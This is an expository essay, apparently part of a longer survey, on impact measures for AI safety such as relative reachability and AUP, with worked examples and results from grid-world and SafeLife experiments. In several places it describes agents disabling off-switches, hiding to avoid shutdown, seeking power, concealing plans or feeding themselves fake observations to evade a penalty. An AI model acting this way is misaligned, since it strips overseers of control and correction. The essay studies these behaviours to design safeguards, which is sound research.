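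Suppose a room contains a vase that is either intact or broken, and dust that can lie in 100 patterns. That makes 200 states, and with γ at 1 a robot can reach all of them as long as the vase is intact and the dust is loose. If the robot breaks the vase, it loses the 100 states with an intact vase, which scores 0.5. If it instead varnishes the floor and fixes the dust permanently, it can reach only two states and loses the other 198, which scores 0.99. The measure rates varnishing the dust as nearly twice as serious as breaking the vase, only because dust can be arranged in more ways.

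Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, which the system could learn from human feedback. That would make the measure value-laden, and it can also be a clumsy remedy. Suppose the designer gives no weight to the states with a broken vase and equal weight to the rest. Breaking the vase now scores 1, but varnishing the dust still scores 0.99 because it rules out 99 of the 100 weighted states. The designer wants to treat all the dust patterns as the same, and can do so by merging them. The room then has only two states, so breaking the vase scores 0.5 and varnishing the dust scores 0.

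Krakovna came to think that the right amount of merging depends on what people want. In the 2019 discussion of her doubts about impact measures, she considered every description that distinguishes two states whenever people's true reward function values them differently. She concluded that AUP, and a version of relative reachability that allows merging, would give the same penalties under all these descriptions only if the designer defined both measures over the coarsest one. If people care whether there is a vase but not whether it is blue or green, the coarsest description leaves out the color. A designer can't find that description without knowing what people don't care about.

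Equal weights also make each further loss add less to the relative reachability score, though more damage still scores as worse. With many vases that can each be intact or broken, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, and breaking the second puts half of the rest out of reach. Ten broken vases score 0.999 and the eleventh adds less than 0.0005, so a robot that has already done a lot of damage has almost no reason to stop.

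*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes protecting options because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent gets extra reward for how well it could complete a second task, which is to reach a state drawn uniformly at random. It gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible by default. When each action has only one possible result, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

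Equal weights amount to a forecast that people are as likely to ask for a broken vase and dust in pattern 37 as for any other state of the room. This forecast uses no information about what people want, and it is obviously wrong. The 2020 paper leaves open whether the agent should instead learn the distribution of tasks from people.

### How AUP calculates a penalty

AUP replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent is not asked to pursue. For each one, the agent works out how much it could collect over time if it took a certain action now and then devoted itself to that goal. Turner and colleagues call this number Q and define the penalty for action a in state s as

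Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and the sum runs over the auxiliary rewards. The bars mean that an improvement in the agent's prospects counts as much as a decline. Relative reachability corresponds to a special case with one auxiliary reward for each state, in which only declines count.

The robot in the dusty room now has three auxiliary rewards and three possible actions. It can break the vase, varnish the dust, or take control of the building's other robots, which would let it do three times as much work of any kind. The numbers show how much reward it could still collect.

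| Auxiliary reward for | Do nothing | Break the vase | Varnish the dust | Take over the other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Polishing the vase | 8 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Stacking boxes by the door | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Penalty | 0 | 18 | 0 | 48 |

Now suppose the designer replaces the two vase rewards with rewards for sweeping the dust into spirals and into stars, again worth 10 and 8 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase now has a penalty of 0, and varnishing the dust has a penalty of 18. The penalty for taking over the other robots is still 48. Changing the auxiliary rewards reverses which of the two minor side effects has the larger penalty, but does not change the penalty for seizing power.

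Turner and colleagues multiply the penalty by the weight λ and divide it by a scale before subtracting it from the task reward. The scale can be the total the agent could collect by doing nothing, which is 24 here. With their usual λ of 0.67, breaking the vase under the first set incurs a penalty of about 0.5, and taking over the robots incurs one of about 1.34. If the task is worth 1 point, the robot gains nothing by taking over the others to complete it, but it might still break the vase if there is no other way through.

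Turner and colleagues had in mind the common case where designers write a faulty reward function, notice the fault and correct it. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if the auxiliary rewards don't include it.

### Why arbitrary goals might be enough

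Turner's 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* offers a reason why the content of the auxiliary rewards might hardly matter. Almost every goal is easier to achieve with more power. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips uses up resources that would have served other goals, and an agent that acquires a fleet of robots improves its prospects for nearly all of them. Both actions greatly change the value of almost any auxiliary reward, while making one paperclip changes it very little.

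A theorem in the essay also shows that if an action changes how well the agent could do at its own goal, it changes how well the agent could do at some other goal. An agent therefore can't make progress without incurring some penalty, provided that the measure covers every goal a computer could represent. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a large penalty when the harm is large, and a designer who samples thirty goals from that set may miss the ones the action affects.

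*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the usual way of making "almost every goal" precise. An agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right that has more options. Most reward functions favor the right room over the left and either room over shutdown. Suppose there are three final states on the right, two on the left, and one in which the agent is off. If a goal gives each state a random score, the best state is on the right half the time, on the left a third of the time, and the shutdown state a sixth of the time.

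These proportions depend on how someone describes the states, as distance did with the three clocks. If the description recorded ten postures in which the robot could shut itself down, shutdown would contain ten of fifteen final states and would be the best choice for two thirds of random goals. Yet the robot wouldn't gain power by switching itself off. The power argument therefore needs a sensible description of the options, though not necessarily one based on what people value. Owning more machines or money helps with so many goals that it should count as gaining power under most reasonable descriptions.

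Turner hoped to avoid describing the world altogether. An auxiliary reward can depend on what the agent observes, such as camera images, without any reference to vases or dust. When Krakovna worried that random goals would mostly concern irrelevant factors such as the position of air molecules, Turner replied that the version he proposed for the real world would not respond to those factors alone. Using observations removes the need for a list of objects, but it makes the measure depend heavily on the agent's sensors. According to the essay, an agent might build a device that feeds it whatever observations keep the auxiliary values steady while the agent pursues its main goal without restraint.

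The essay even suggests that one auxiliary reward might be enough, such as a constant reward for every moment the agent remains switched on. This reward contains almost no information about human wishes. It might penalize an agent for making itself impossible to shut down, but in the dusty room it would give both the broken vase and the varnished dust a penalty of zero.

### Impact as something that happens to someone

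In 2019 Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, stopped trying to define a difference between two worlds and began a series of essays, *Reframing Impact*, in which he tried to explain why some events seem like a big deal to people. He argued that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want.

One of his examples concerns the Pebblehoarders, imaginary robots on a distant planet who value only collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, they lose everything that matters to them, while people on Earth merely find the event odd. People being tortured on another planet would matter to humans but not to the Pebblehoarders. But an asteroid that strikes Earth is a disaster for anyone there, including a visiting Pebblehoarder, because a destroyed robot can't collect pebbles.

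Turner therefore divided impact into two parts. Value impact matters to agents with particular goals, while objective impact matters to agents in general. A promotion can have both, since the new position appeals to someone who wants that kind of job and the extra money is useful for almost anything. *Deducing Impact*, another essay in the series, points out that impact also depends on where someone is and what they already expected. The asteroid's impact is objective because it affects agents whatever their goals, but a Pebblehoarder on its own planet loses nothing.

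*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* uses this theory to argue that the earlier measures measured the wrong thing. Rearranging a group of stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but make no difference to us. Losing your keys or being locked in a room changes very little physically and may matter a great deal. Turner also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first without knowing what anything is made of and then with their usual knowledge of physics. He predicts that the bonus would feel equally important in both cases, which would be strange if people judged impact by comparing detailed descriptions of the world.

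These examples are persuasive about what people mean by a big deal. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who commented on the essay, gave a similar one. Moving a pile of money from the Moon to another star makes no difference to someone who could not have reached it in either place. But thought experiments about human intuitions can't show which quantity a designer should penalize. The torture of strangers far away would seem a big deal to most people, although it might not affect their ability to get anything for themselves. The theory covers this case only if the things people want include that others not suffer.

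The division also gives the neutral designer a more modest aim, which is to measure only objective impact. Such a measure needs no information about human goals in particular, so it could be value-agnostic and still prevent the agent from seizing everyone's resources. It would miss the loss of things that only people, or only some people, care about. Even objective impact depends on which agents count as typical. A gas that kills every animal and leaves machines unharmed would ruin the plans of nearly all living creatures, but might barely affect a robot's ability to pursue a randomly chosen goal.

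### Knowing what people want, including the ghosts

A commenter called riceissa argued that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to calculate how much an action affects people's ability to get what they want. This seemed harder than counting changes in the state of the world. Without that understanding, the AI would either do nothing or make serious mistakes. Designers would therefore have to make progress on value learning first, and riceissa did not see what the theory would then add to safety.

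Matthew Barnett, another commenter, replied that the measure can tolerate larger errors than a full account of human values can. An AI that maximizes a slightly wrong goal may cause a catastrophe, but one that uses slightly wrong auxiliary rewards probably won't. The vase example supports him, since breaking the vase has the same penalty if the designer replaces the reward for polishing it with a similar reward for painting it. But his reply applies only when the auxiliary rewards are nearly right. When they concerned dust instead, the vase lost all its protection.

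Turner agreed with Barnett and added that the theory describes why things matter to people and is not a design for an AI, so an AI need not calculate the theory's quantity. He suggested looking for a design that doesn't require inferring people's values, which seemed hard. As a hint, he asked why an AI with a goal would have any reason to harm people catastrophically, and whether it would have the same reason to harm Pebblehoarders. If an AI would take resources from either group because resources are useful, a designer can try to remove that motive without knowing what either group values.

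This is a good answer to riceissa about one kind of catastrophe, but it doesn't make the theory itself neutral. "Ability to get what people want" is a clearly value-laden category, and the method avoids it only by measuring something else in the hope that the two are correlated.

Wentworth later raised a problem that would remain even if the AI understood people perfectly. People's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things may not exist. For example, someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If the AI protects this person's ability to believe the ghosts are happy, it can do so by deceiving the person. If it instead protects the person's ability to make the ghosts happy, it has to work out which actions affect the happiness of something that doesn't exist.

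Turner accepted the point and added a worse case. Suppose someone is driving towards a cliff and is about to realize it. The realization would lower their estimate of what they can still achieve, so an AI that protects that estimate has a reason to distract them. He conceded that the mathematics was not good enough for an AI to use as an explicit objective. AUP tries to avoid this problem by penalizing behaviour that would take away people's power, so that the AI does not interfere with them even though it isn't trying to help them.

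### Choices that remain with the designer

Krakovna and colleagues note that relative reachability and AUP share a general form. A designer picks sources of value, such as states or goals, weights each one, compares what is attainable now with the baseline, and decides whether gains count as well as losses. Each step can involve a judgement about what matters.

Value judgements enter AUP most obviously through its auxiliary rewards. *Towards a New Impact Measure* claims that AUP needs no list of effects and no judgement about which effects are good or bad, and marks the method as value-agnostic. But it also predicts that agents in the near future will need auxiliary rewards related to the things they should be careful with. For a robot on a factory floor, these might concern cleaning and stacking pallets. Choosing these rewards means deciding that pallets matter more than dust, although this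 may take far less knowledge than listing everything the robot must not do.

Designers can also add a reward for one thing they are sure they want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* optionally includes an auxiliary reward of 1 when the shutdown button works and 0 when it doesn't. The proofs do not depend on this choice, as long as the auxiliary rewards are varied enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further and allows any scoring function in place of the attainable values. Its method also adjusts the penalty weight as the agent runs, to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. This guarantee is useful only if someone has specified what counts as a violation.

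It is hard to decide whether a measure should count gains as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off and it hides. Hiding improves its prospects for almost every auxiliary goal, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalize it. Turner and colleagues therefore count changes in both directions. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains may also prevent the agent from making desirable improvements. For example, a measure that counts gains penalizes the agent for building a road that makes every later task easier.

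Someone also has to decide how much impact to allow. In the 2018 essay, Turner measures impact in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and gives the agent a budget of those units. He proposes starting with a tiny budget and raising it until the agent becomes useful. Someone still has to judge when the agent is useful enough, and Turner said he knew of no value-free way to find the lowest workable and safe budget automatically.

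### What each baseline assumes

Turner and colleagues point out that each common baseline depends on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world is already well arranged when the agent arrives. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way will arrange the world well if the agent doesn't interfere. For the stepwise baseline, it is that people and other processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. These assumptions don't specify what people want, but each can be wrong about whether people are getting it. For instance, the starting-state baseline gave the robot in the vase room a reason to break the toy train.

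Under an inaction baseline, an agent gets no penalty for anything that would have happened if it had done nothing. "Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks" (2020) says that the default course of action can lead to bad outcomes, but that these don't count as side effects because the agent did not cause them. If a robot walks past a child who is drowning in a pond, the child's death adds nothing to the robot's penalty. Many people think causing harm is morally different from allowing it, but others disagree, and a designer who uses an inaction baseline has taken a side. This judgement is at least a limited one, since the designer doesn't have to describe the rest of human values.

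The stepwise version can also treat harm the agent did cause as part of the default, as with the unfinished nuclear plant. In an example from the same paper, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. The measure penalizes the agent for opening the door, but after that a broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The paper recommends comparing with inaction from the beginning, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. But that baseline can lead to offsetting, as with the vase on the conveyor belt.

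How far ahead the agent compares the results can matter just as much. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent remains on, with a discount factor of 0.996, and people will switch it off in two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points in the long run. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for escaping human control is therefore only 1 point. Turner and colleagues correct this by assuming that the agent does nothing for several more steps and comparing its prospects after that. By then, an agent that left the switch alone has been turned off and can collect no more points, so the penalty is very large.

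Other people make the baseline harder to choose, because the designer has to decide who is responsible for what they do. If an office robot is penalized for every broken mug, including those that people break, it has a reason to police the office and take the mugs away. If the designer exempts whatever people break, the robot can avoid a penalty by placing a mug where somebody will knock it over. Turner calls the first problem clinginess and the second scapegoating. He had earlier taken the trade-off between them as strong evidence against any simple definition of impact.

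Turner later argued that AUP avoids both. The agent has little reason to prevent what people would have done anyway, because that happens whether or not the agent acts. It also can't reduce its penalty by persuading someone else to do the damage, because that changes its own prospects as much as doing the damage directly. But the same essay lists concealment among the ways to cheat. If people would react strongly to a plan, for instance by changing how they treat the agent, their reaction adds to the plan's impact, so the agent can lower its penalty by keeping the plan secret. Turner proposed penalizing any step that does not bring the agent closer to its main goal. He expected this to work but did not prove it.

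### Whose options count

A designer could in principle apply the general form to anyone's options, but AUP and the future-task approach both use the agent's own. Balogh (2026) makes this point in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and contrasts the two measures with a method that judges actions by their consequences for the person affected. Turner deliberately chose to use the agent's options. He had considered measuring what humanity can attain, but found this complicated and thought that using the agent's own prospects led to better behaviour.

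Using the robot's options as a stand-in for people's makes sense if the robot will keep serving the same people. If it can still put flowers in the vase, its owner can still ask it to. The substitution is less reassuring when the robot and the people around it need different things. The measure would penalize releasing a gas that kills animals and spares machines mainly because dead people can't switch the robot off or otherwise affect its prospects, and it would not count the loss to the people themselves.

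A person can also lose influence while every state of the world remains reachable. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers an assistant that helps one person and gradually reduces what a bystander can bring about through their own actions. An assistant might, for example, take over a kitchen and decide when to unlock the door. The bystander can still eat there whenever the assistant allows it, so states that include a meal remain reachable. A measure based on reachability would show no change, although the bystander can no longer decide to have dinner. The paper therefore recommends measuring empowerment, which is how strongly the bystander's own choices affect what happens next.

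Empowerment has its own flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed. It depends on how much control a person has, regardless of what they can do with it. If an agent destroys a vase and replaces it with a plate of sushi, a person's empowerment may stay the same.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a measure by Heitzig and Potham that is closer to AUP but scores a human's ability to achieve goals. For each possible goal, the robot estimates how likely the person would be to achieve it if they tried, with later success counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps scores 0.73. The robot bases its estimate on a model of how the person behaves, not on what an ideal planner could do in their place, so a machine the person doesn't know how to operate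 adds nothing to their power.

This measure would detect the locked kitchen without any information about which goals the person has. However, it does require a list of possible goals. The obvious list, which treats every goal as a set of states, leaves out goals like "never enter the room" because they depend on the whole course of events rather than only on where things end up. *Goal Revelation* departs from the original measure partly for this reason.

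The options that matter may also belong to a particular role. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) contrasts AUP, which protects a single agent's options, with its own focus on whether a supervisor can still intervene in a group of AI agents as they come to depend on one another. Protecting the supervisor's options is probably right for a company that wants to keep control of its software, but it would serve the company's customers poorly if they needed protection from the supervisor.

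When a measure covers several people, their options will conflict. A new lock on a front door increases what the householder can do and reduces what a burglar can do. If the designer counts both people's options equally, installing the lock may score no better than breaking it. The designer can favor the householder only by deciding that some options deserve less protection than others, which is easier to decide for burglary than for some other conflicts.

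## Experiments with arbitrary and learned targets of protection

If AUP works with almost any set of goals, researchers should be able to pick the goals at random and still get an agent that leaves important things alone. They tried this in several simulated worlds in 2019 and 2020. During the same period, other researchers instead had agents infer from people's behaviour what to protect. All these agents were far simpler than present-day AI systems, so the experiments are now mostly of historical interest as engineering, but they still bear on whether a measure can protect the right things when nobody has specified them.

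### Random goals in five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds with a few dozen states each. In four of them the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth, for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. Each world also had one way to do damage: pushing a crate into a corner from which the agent could not retrieve it, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

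The researchers deducted 2 points for the damage but hid the deduction from the agent. An agent scored 1 if it reached the goal without damage, 0 if it stood still, and −1 if it wedged the crate on its way to the goal. The auxiliary rewards contained no information about the deduction either, because each of the 30 that the researchers drew for each trial gave every state of the grid a random number between 0 and 1.

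The full version of AUP achieved the best possible result in all five worlds. An agent with no penalty wedged the crate, hit the person and disabled the switch. An agent with the relative reachability penalty did not wedge the crate or hit the person, but it disabled the switch, because staying on does not put any state out of reach. It also put the vase back on the belt, because its penalty used an inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The comparison is therefore better evidence about those two choices than about whether a designer should protect goals or states.

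A simpler version of AUP, which did not look ahead to delayed effects, left the off-switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. But reaching a goal square ended the run, after which the agent could collect none of the auxiliary rewards, so it gained 1 point for finishing and lost λ. With λ above 1 it never finished, so no weight made this version both leave the off-switch alone and complete its task in the worlds with a goal square.

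Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate. Turner and colleagues argued that if the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't wedge the crate".

A simple calculation shows why so few random auxiliary rewards can be enough. Suppose the agent can reach 100 states, and wedging the crate leaves it with only 10. To maximise one of these rewards, the agent would go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. There is a 90% chance that wedging the crate puts that state out of reach, so with five random rewards, the agent almost certainly loses the best state for at least one of them.

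The loss is also large enough to make the agent take a longer route to avoid wedging the crate. The best of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 is about 0.99 on average, while the best of 10 is about 0.91, so wedging the crate reduces what the agent could collect by roughly 8%. With the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.055. Because their discount factor was 0.996, a route two steps longer reduces the value of the task reward by only 0.008.

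This calculation protects the crate without referring to it, because wedging the crate rules out many states. It would also protect anything else whose loss ruled out many states, including the dust that relative reachability weighted more heavily than the vase. The experiment supports the claim that random goals can protect things nobody listed, but it doesn't show that they do so in proportion to how much people care about those things.

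### A world with billions of states

Assigning a random number to every state is practical only in a tiny world. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder environment, based on John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a large grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. Four live cells in a two-by-two block are stable, because each has three live neighbours. If two of them disappear, the other two die as well.

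The agent moves around this grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns often lie between or right next to these squares and cells, but they don't affect its reward. Many are fragile, so a careless agent destroys a lot of them.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learned to compress each view of the game into one number from which it could roughly reconstruct the view. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from different situations, and another 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty. The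 researchers compared this agent with one trained by the same method without the penalty.

| Task | Task reward, relative to no penalty | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

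AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. It did best in the task Turner and colleagues had used to adjust its settings, where it caused 28% of the side effects of the agent without a penalty. When they later reran that task with the same settings on newly generated levels, the figure was just over half. They acknowledged that performance seemed to depend on which levels the game had generated.

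A much cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its initial state. In the three tasks without yellow cells, this agent did better than AUP on side effects in two and about as well in the third, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. AUP's advantage was that it spared a good share of the green cells while still completing its tasks.

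The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on, so an agent could have learned to avoid particular green patterns instead of fragile things in general. A further experiment partly addresses this objection by using a new level for every episode. AUP agents still caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty at every setting Turner and colleagues tried.

It is less clear how arbitrary the auxiliary reward was. Nobody chose it with green cells in mind, but an autoencoder has to capture what varies between views, and in this game that probably includes the patterns of living cells. Turner and colleagues also tried a reward that was a randomly weighted sum of the brightness of different parts of the view. It removed 48% of the side effects when yellow cells kept appearing but made little difference in the other tasks. The autoencoder's reward therefore contained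 useful information that a purely random one lacked. The method still counts as value-agnostic because that information was about the game, not about what anyone wanted.

In SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. This fits poorly with the theory behind AUP, which implies that more auxiliary rewards should help, because preserving many goals makes the agent more likely to preserve the right one. More rewards had helped in the small grids. Turner and colleagues were surprised by the SafeLife result and left its cause open. They also suspected that the penalty was helping the agent learn its task, since the AUP agent sometimes learned faster than the agent without a penalty. Part of AUP's success may therefore not have come from protecting options.

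The penalty weight λ mattered here too. In the standard setting, it rose gradually to 0.1. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving.

Two later methods rely less on arbitrary goals. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent on a penalty signal that SafeLife can supply at each step, and it reports side effects on levels outside the training set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces AUP's random goals with scores from weaker overseers, and it reports that these overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned programming agent.

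### Random future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task method in another set of grid worlds, most of which had one hazard. For each estimate, the agent randomly sampled ten of its possible future tasks. They compared this agent with one that received no extra reward and one that received extra reward for being able to return to its starting state.

The agent that could get extra reward for returning to its starting state spared a vase, because it could reach the goal without doing anything irreversible. It failed when a box blocked the way. It could push the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck permanently, or to one side, where it could still be moved in a later task. Neither option let the agent restore the exact starting state, so it lost the extra reward either way and took the quicker route, which pushed the box into the corner. The future-task agent pushed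 the box to the side, because some of its possible future tasks required moving the box.

In another test environment, a dish of sushi travelled along a conveyor belt towards a person who would eat it. A future-task agent with no baseline took the sushi off the belt in every episode, because tasks involving the sushi would be impossible once the person had eaten it. With an inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi on the belt.

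These results come from an exact version of the method, which caused no side effects in the worlds it could handle. This version ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, so the researchers could use only a neural network there, which estimated how well the agent would do on future tasks.

The approximate version was less reliable even in simple worlds. It broke the vase in about 12% of episodes and misplaced the single box in about 22%. In puzzles with two and three boxes, it caused an average of 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 2 and 3 for an agent with no extra reward. It therefore prevented 88% of the side effects in the vase world but only 65% in the largest puzzle. This is weak evidence that the approximate version becomes less effective as worlds get more complex, because the worlds also differ in other ways.

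The researchers set the extra reward to the highest strength at which the agent could still earn full reward on its current task, or at least 90% of it for the approximate version. This requires knowing the task but not what people mind losing. The choice was more neutral than in their earlier work on relative reachability, where they had consulted a hidden performance score.

### Who decided what counted as damage

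In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the rule for scoring the results. In SafeLife, the safety score covers only the green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley run the game with and without the agent, sample 1,000 states after the end of each run, and calculate how often each square contains a green cell. The score is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. A green cell that disappears adds 1, so destroying a stable block of four adds 4. A green cell that ends up one square away adds about 0.2, and one that ends up five squares away adds about 0.76.

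This rule combines a baseline with a deviation measure, so it is an impact measure with a protected variable. Wainwright and Eckersley describe it as a heuristic that suits SafeLife and agrees with human intuition. They kept it out of training because, they wrote, it "would be cheating" to penalize an agent for disturbing green cells but not yellow ones, when the agent is supposed to avoid damage without knowing how they will test it.

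Hiding the scoring rule from the agent makes the test fair, but it doesn't make the rule neutral. Suppose a gardener used the same game to train a robot, with the green patterns standing for weeds. The gardener would prefer the agent that trampled the most green. AUP would behave exactly as before, because its auxiliary reward would be the same, but the gardener would count its previously good results as bad.

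The pallet in the small grids is a more troubling case. Turner and colleagues counted stopping it as damage because they did not want the agent to impede workers. If the pallet were a runaway truck, anyone would want the agent to stop it before it hit a person. But the squares, movements and random goals could be the same in both cases, and the AUP agent would then let the truck pass too.

The scoring rule also limits what the experiments can show about the "correct" goal. Turner and colleagues report that AUP in SafeLife preserves the agent's ability to pursue the true reward function, which fully expresses what the designers want. But they defined that function to include their preference for keeping the green patterns. So an agent with an arbitrary auxiliary reward preserved much of what the researchers had chosen to protect.

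Their choice was reasonable. The green patterns are often fragile, while the yellow patterns regrow when disturbed, so an agent might discover the difference without a preference for either color. Wainwright and Eckersley had this in mind when they suggested giving agents an incentive to keep states reversible. People often care about things that are easy to break and hard to replace, and success in SafeLife is evidence that AUP can protect many such things.

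These tests are limited because they share an assumption with the methods. AUP protects options, and most of the tests define damage as the loss of an option, such as a crate nobody can move or a pattern that will not grow back. A harder test would separate irreversible effects from effects that people mind. For example, the agent might have to choose between briefly hurting a person, without lasting injury, and permanently scattering a pile of rubbish. A measure that protects options would probably favor hurting the person. None of the worlds above presents that choice.

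### When a change is an improvement

Lindner and colleagues argue that avoiding change is the wrong target. Their chemical plant example, in which a little poison is favored over a lot of oxygen, shows that a measure may favor a harmful change over a harmless one. They also argue that a measure may discourage changes that people would welcome. If the system running the plant discovers that it can also remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, it obviously should, but a penalty on changes to the surroundings gives it a reason not to.

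They concede that very good accidents may be rare. Losing a few of them would matter little for a safeguard against disaster, but it would matter more for an assistant that works in someone's home every day, where many useful things go beyond the literal instructions.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the problem. A toy train in a room runs on batteries and stops after ten steps without a new one. The robot's instructions mention only going to a purple door, but the person who lives there also wants the train to keep running. Relative reachability treats putting a battery in the train as a side effect because using up the battery can't be undone. A penalty on departures from the starting state also treats it as a side effect. Robots with either penalty let the train stop. When the instructions mentioned the train, both robots could keep it running, but only if the penalty was small.

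Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, didn't avoid this here because using a battery is a loss. The robot would have to know that a running train is worth more to the owner than a spare battery.

Lindner and colleagues accept that designers can express this kind of judgement in AUP by including an auxiliary reward for the train and leaving out the one for batteries. But the designer then has to choose rewards that reflect people's values well enough in every situation the agent might meet, which is the difficult and error-prone task that impact measures were meant to make easier.

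Lindner and colleagues also criticize AUP's assumption that the agent does nothing after the action being judged. If a robot considers jumping over a gap, the calculation includes the jump but leaves out anything the robot would do to land safely, so the measure may treat a safe jump as a fall. They suggest assuming that the agent will carry on with its current plan, though they did not test this.

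### Working out what Alice wanted

The robot in Alice's room avoids some of these problems because it infers what she wants from how she has left things. The algorithm by Shah and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. The designers list the features that Alice might care about. In the vase room these are the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and which door someone has reached.
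2. The algorithm gives each feature a provisional weight and calculates how Alice would act if those were her values. It assumes that she chooses almost at random when two options are nearly as good, and almost always picks the better one when the difference is large.
3. It adds up the probability of every path she could have taken that would leave the room as the robot finds it.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the observed room more probable, and repeats the calculation until further adjustments no longer help.

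Suppose Alice could walk through the vase or round it, and the route through it is worth 1 point more to her because it is shorter. In the model, the probability of each route is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The chance that the vase is still intact then depends on how much she values an unbroken vase.

| Value Alice gives to breaking the vase | Chance she walks through it | Chance the vase is intact |
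|---|---|---|
| +5 (she wants it broken) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0 (she doesn't care) | 73% | 27% |
| −5 (she minds) | 2% | 98% |
| −10 (she minds a great deal) | 0.01% | 99.99% |

An intact vase is therefore about 3.7 times as likely when Alice minds as when she doesn't care. But the last two rows differ by less than two percentage points, so an intact vase hardly distinguishes a person who minds from one who would be devastated. If the algorithm chose weights only by how well they explain the room, it would keep increasing the penalty for a broken vase, because a larger penalty always explains an intact vase slightly better. Shah and colleagues prevent this by assuming from the start that weights are probably small.

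The robot can thus infer from the room that Alice wants the vase intact without learning how much she would give up to keep it. The researchers calculated the robot's final reward by multiplying the designer's instructions by a number they tuned and adding the inferred reward. The balance between the task and the vase depends on that number, as it depends on λ in an impact measure.

This method solved the battery problem. One battery was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and it delivered the remaining battery. It also inferred that it should pick apples, because a basket that had once been empty held two, and it continued the harvest although the designers had given it no task. Relative reachability gave the robot no reason to pick the apples. An impact measure can at best stop a robot from doing harm, while this method can also help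 it infer what would be helpful.

### Where the inference goes wrong

The robot broke the vase that stood far from Alice's route, whose survival until then was only weak evidence of whether she cared about it. If reaching it would have meant 6 points' worth of unnecessary walking, the chance that it survived is about 99.8% when she doesn't care about it and practically 100% when she does. Knowing less about Alice can help, because a robot that has no idea where she started also considers starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase.

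Relative reachability and the simple penalty on departures from the starting state both passed this test. Neither depends on whether Alice had a reason to go near the vase. A value-agnostic measure can therefore protect things that learning misses because people have never had occasion to protect them, but it also penalizes changes that people would welcome. Krakovna and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by using a reward for avoiding side effects as the robot's initial assumption about what people want, and then correcting it with human feedback.

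The robot can also infer preferences that Alice doesn't have. It gave carpets a small positive value, because most paths to the door she had used crossed a carpet. In the battery room it concluded that she disliked batteries, since she might have put the battery in the train either to run the train or to get rid of the battery. This mistake did no harm in the experiment, but in a house with a drawer full of batteries, it might lead a robot to throw them away.

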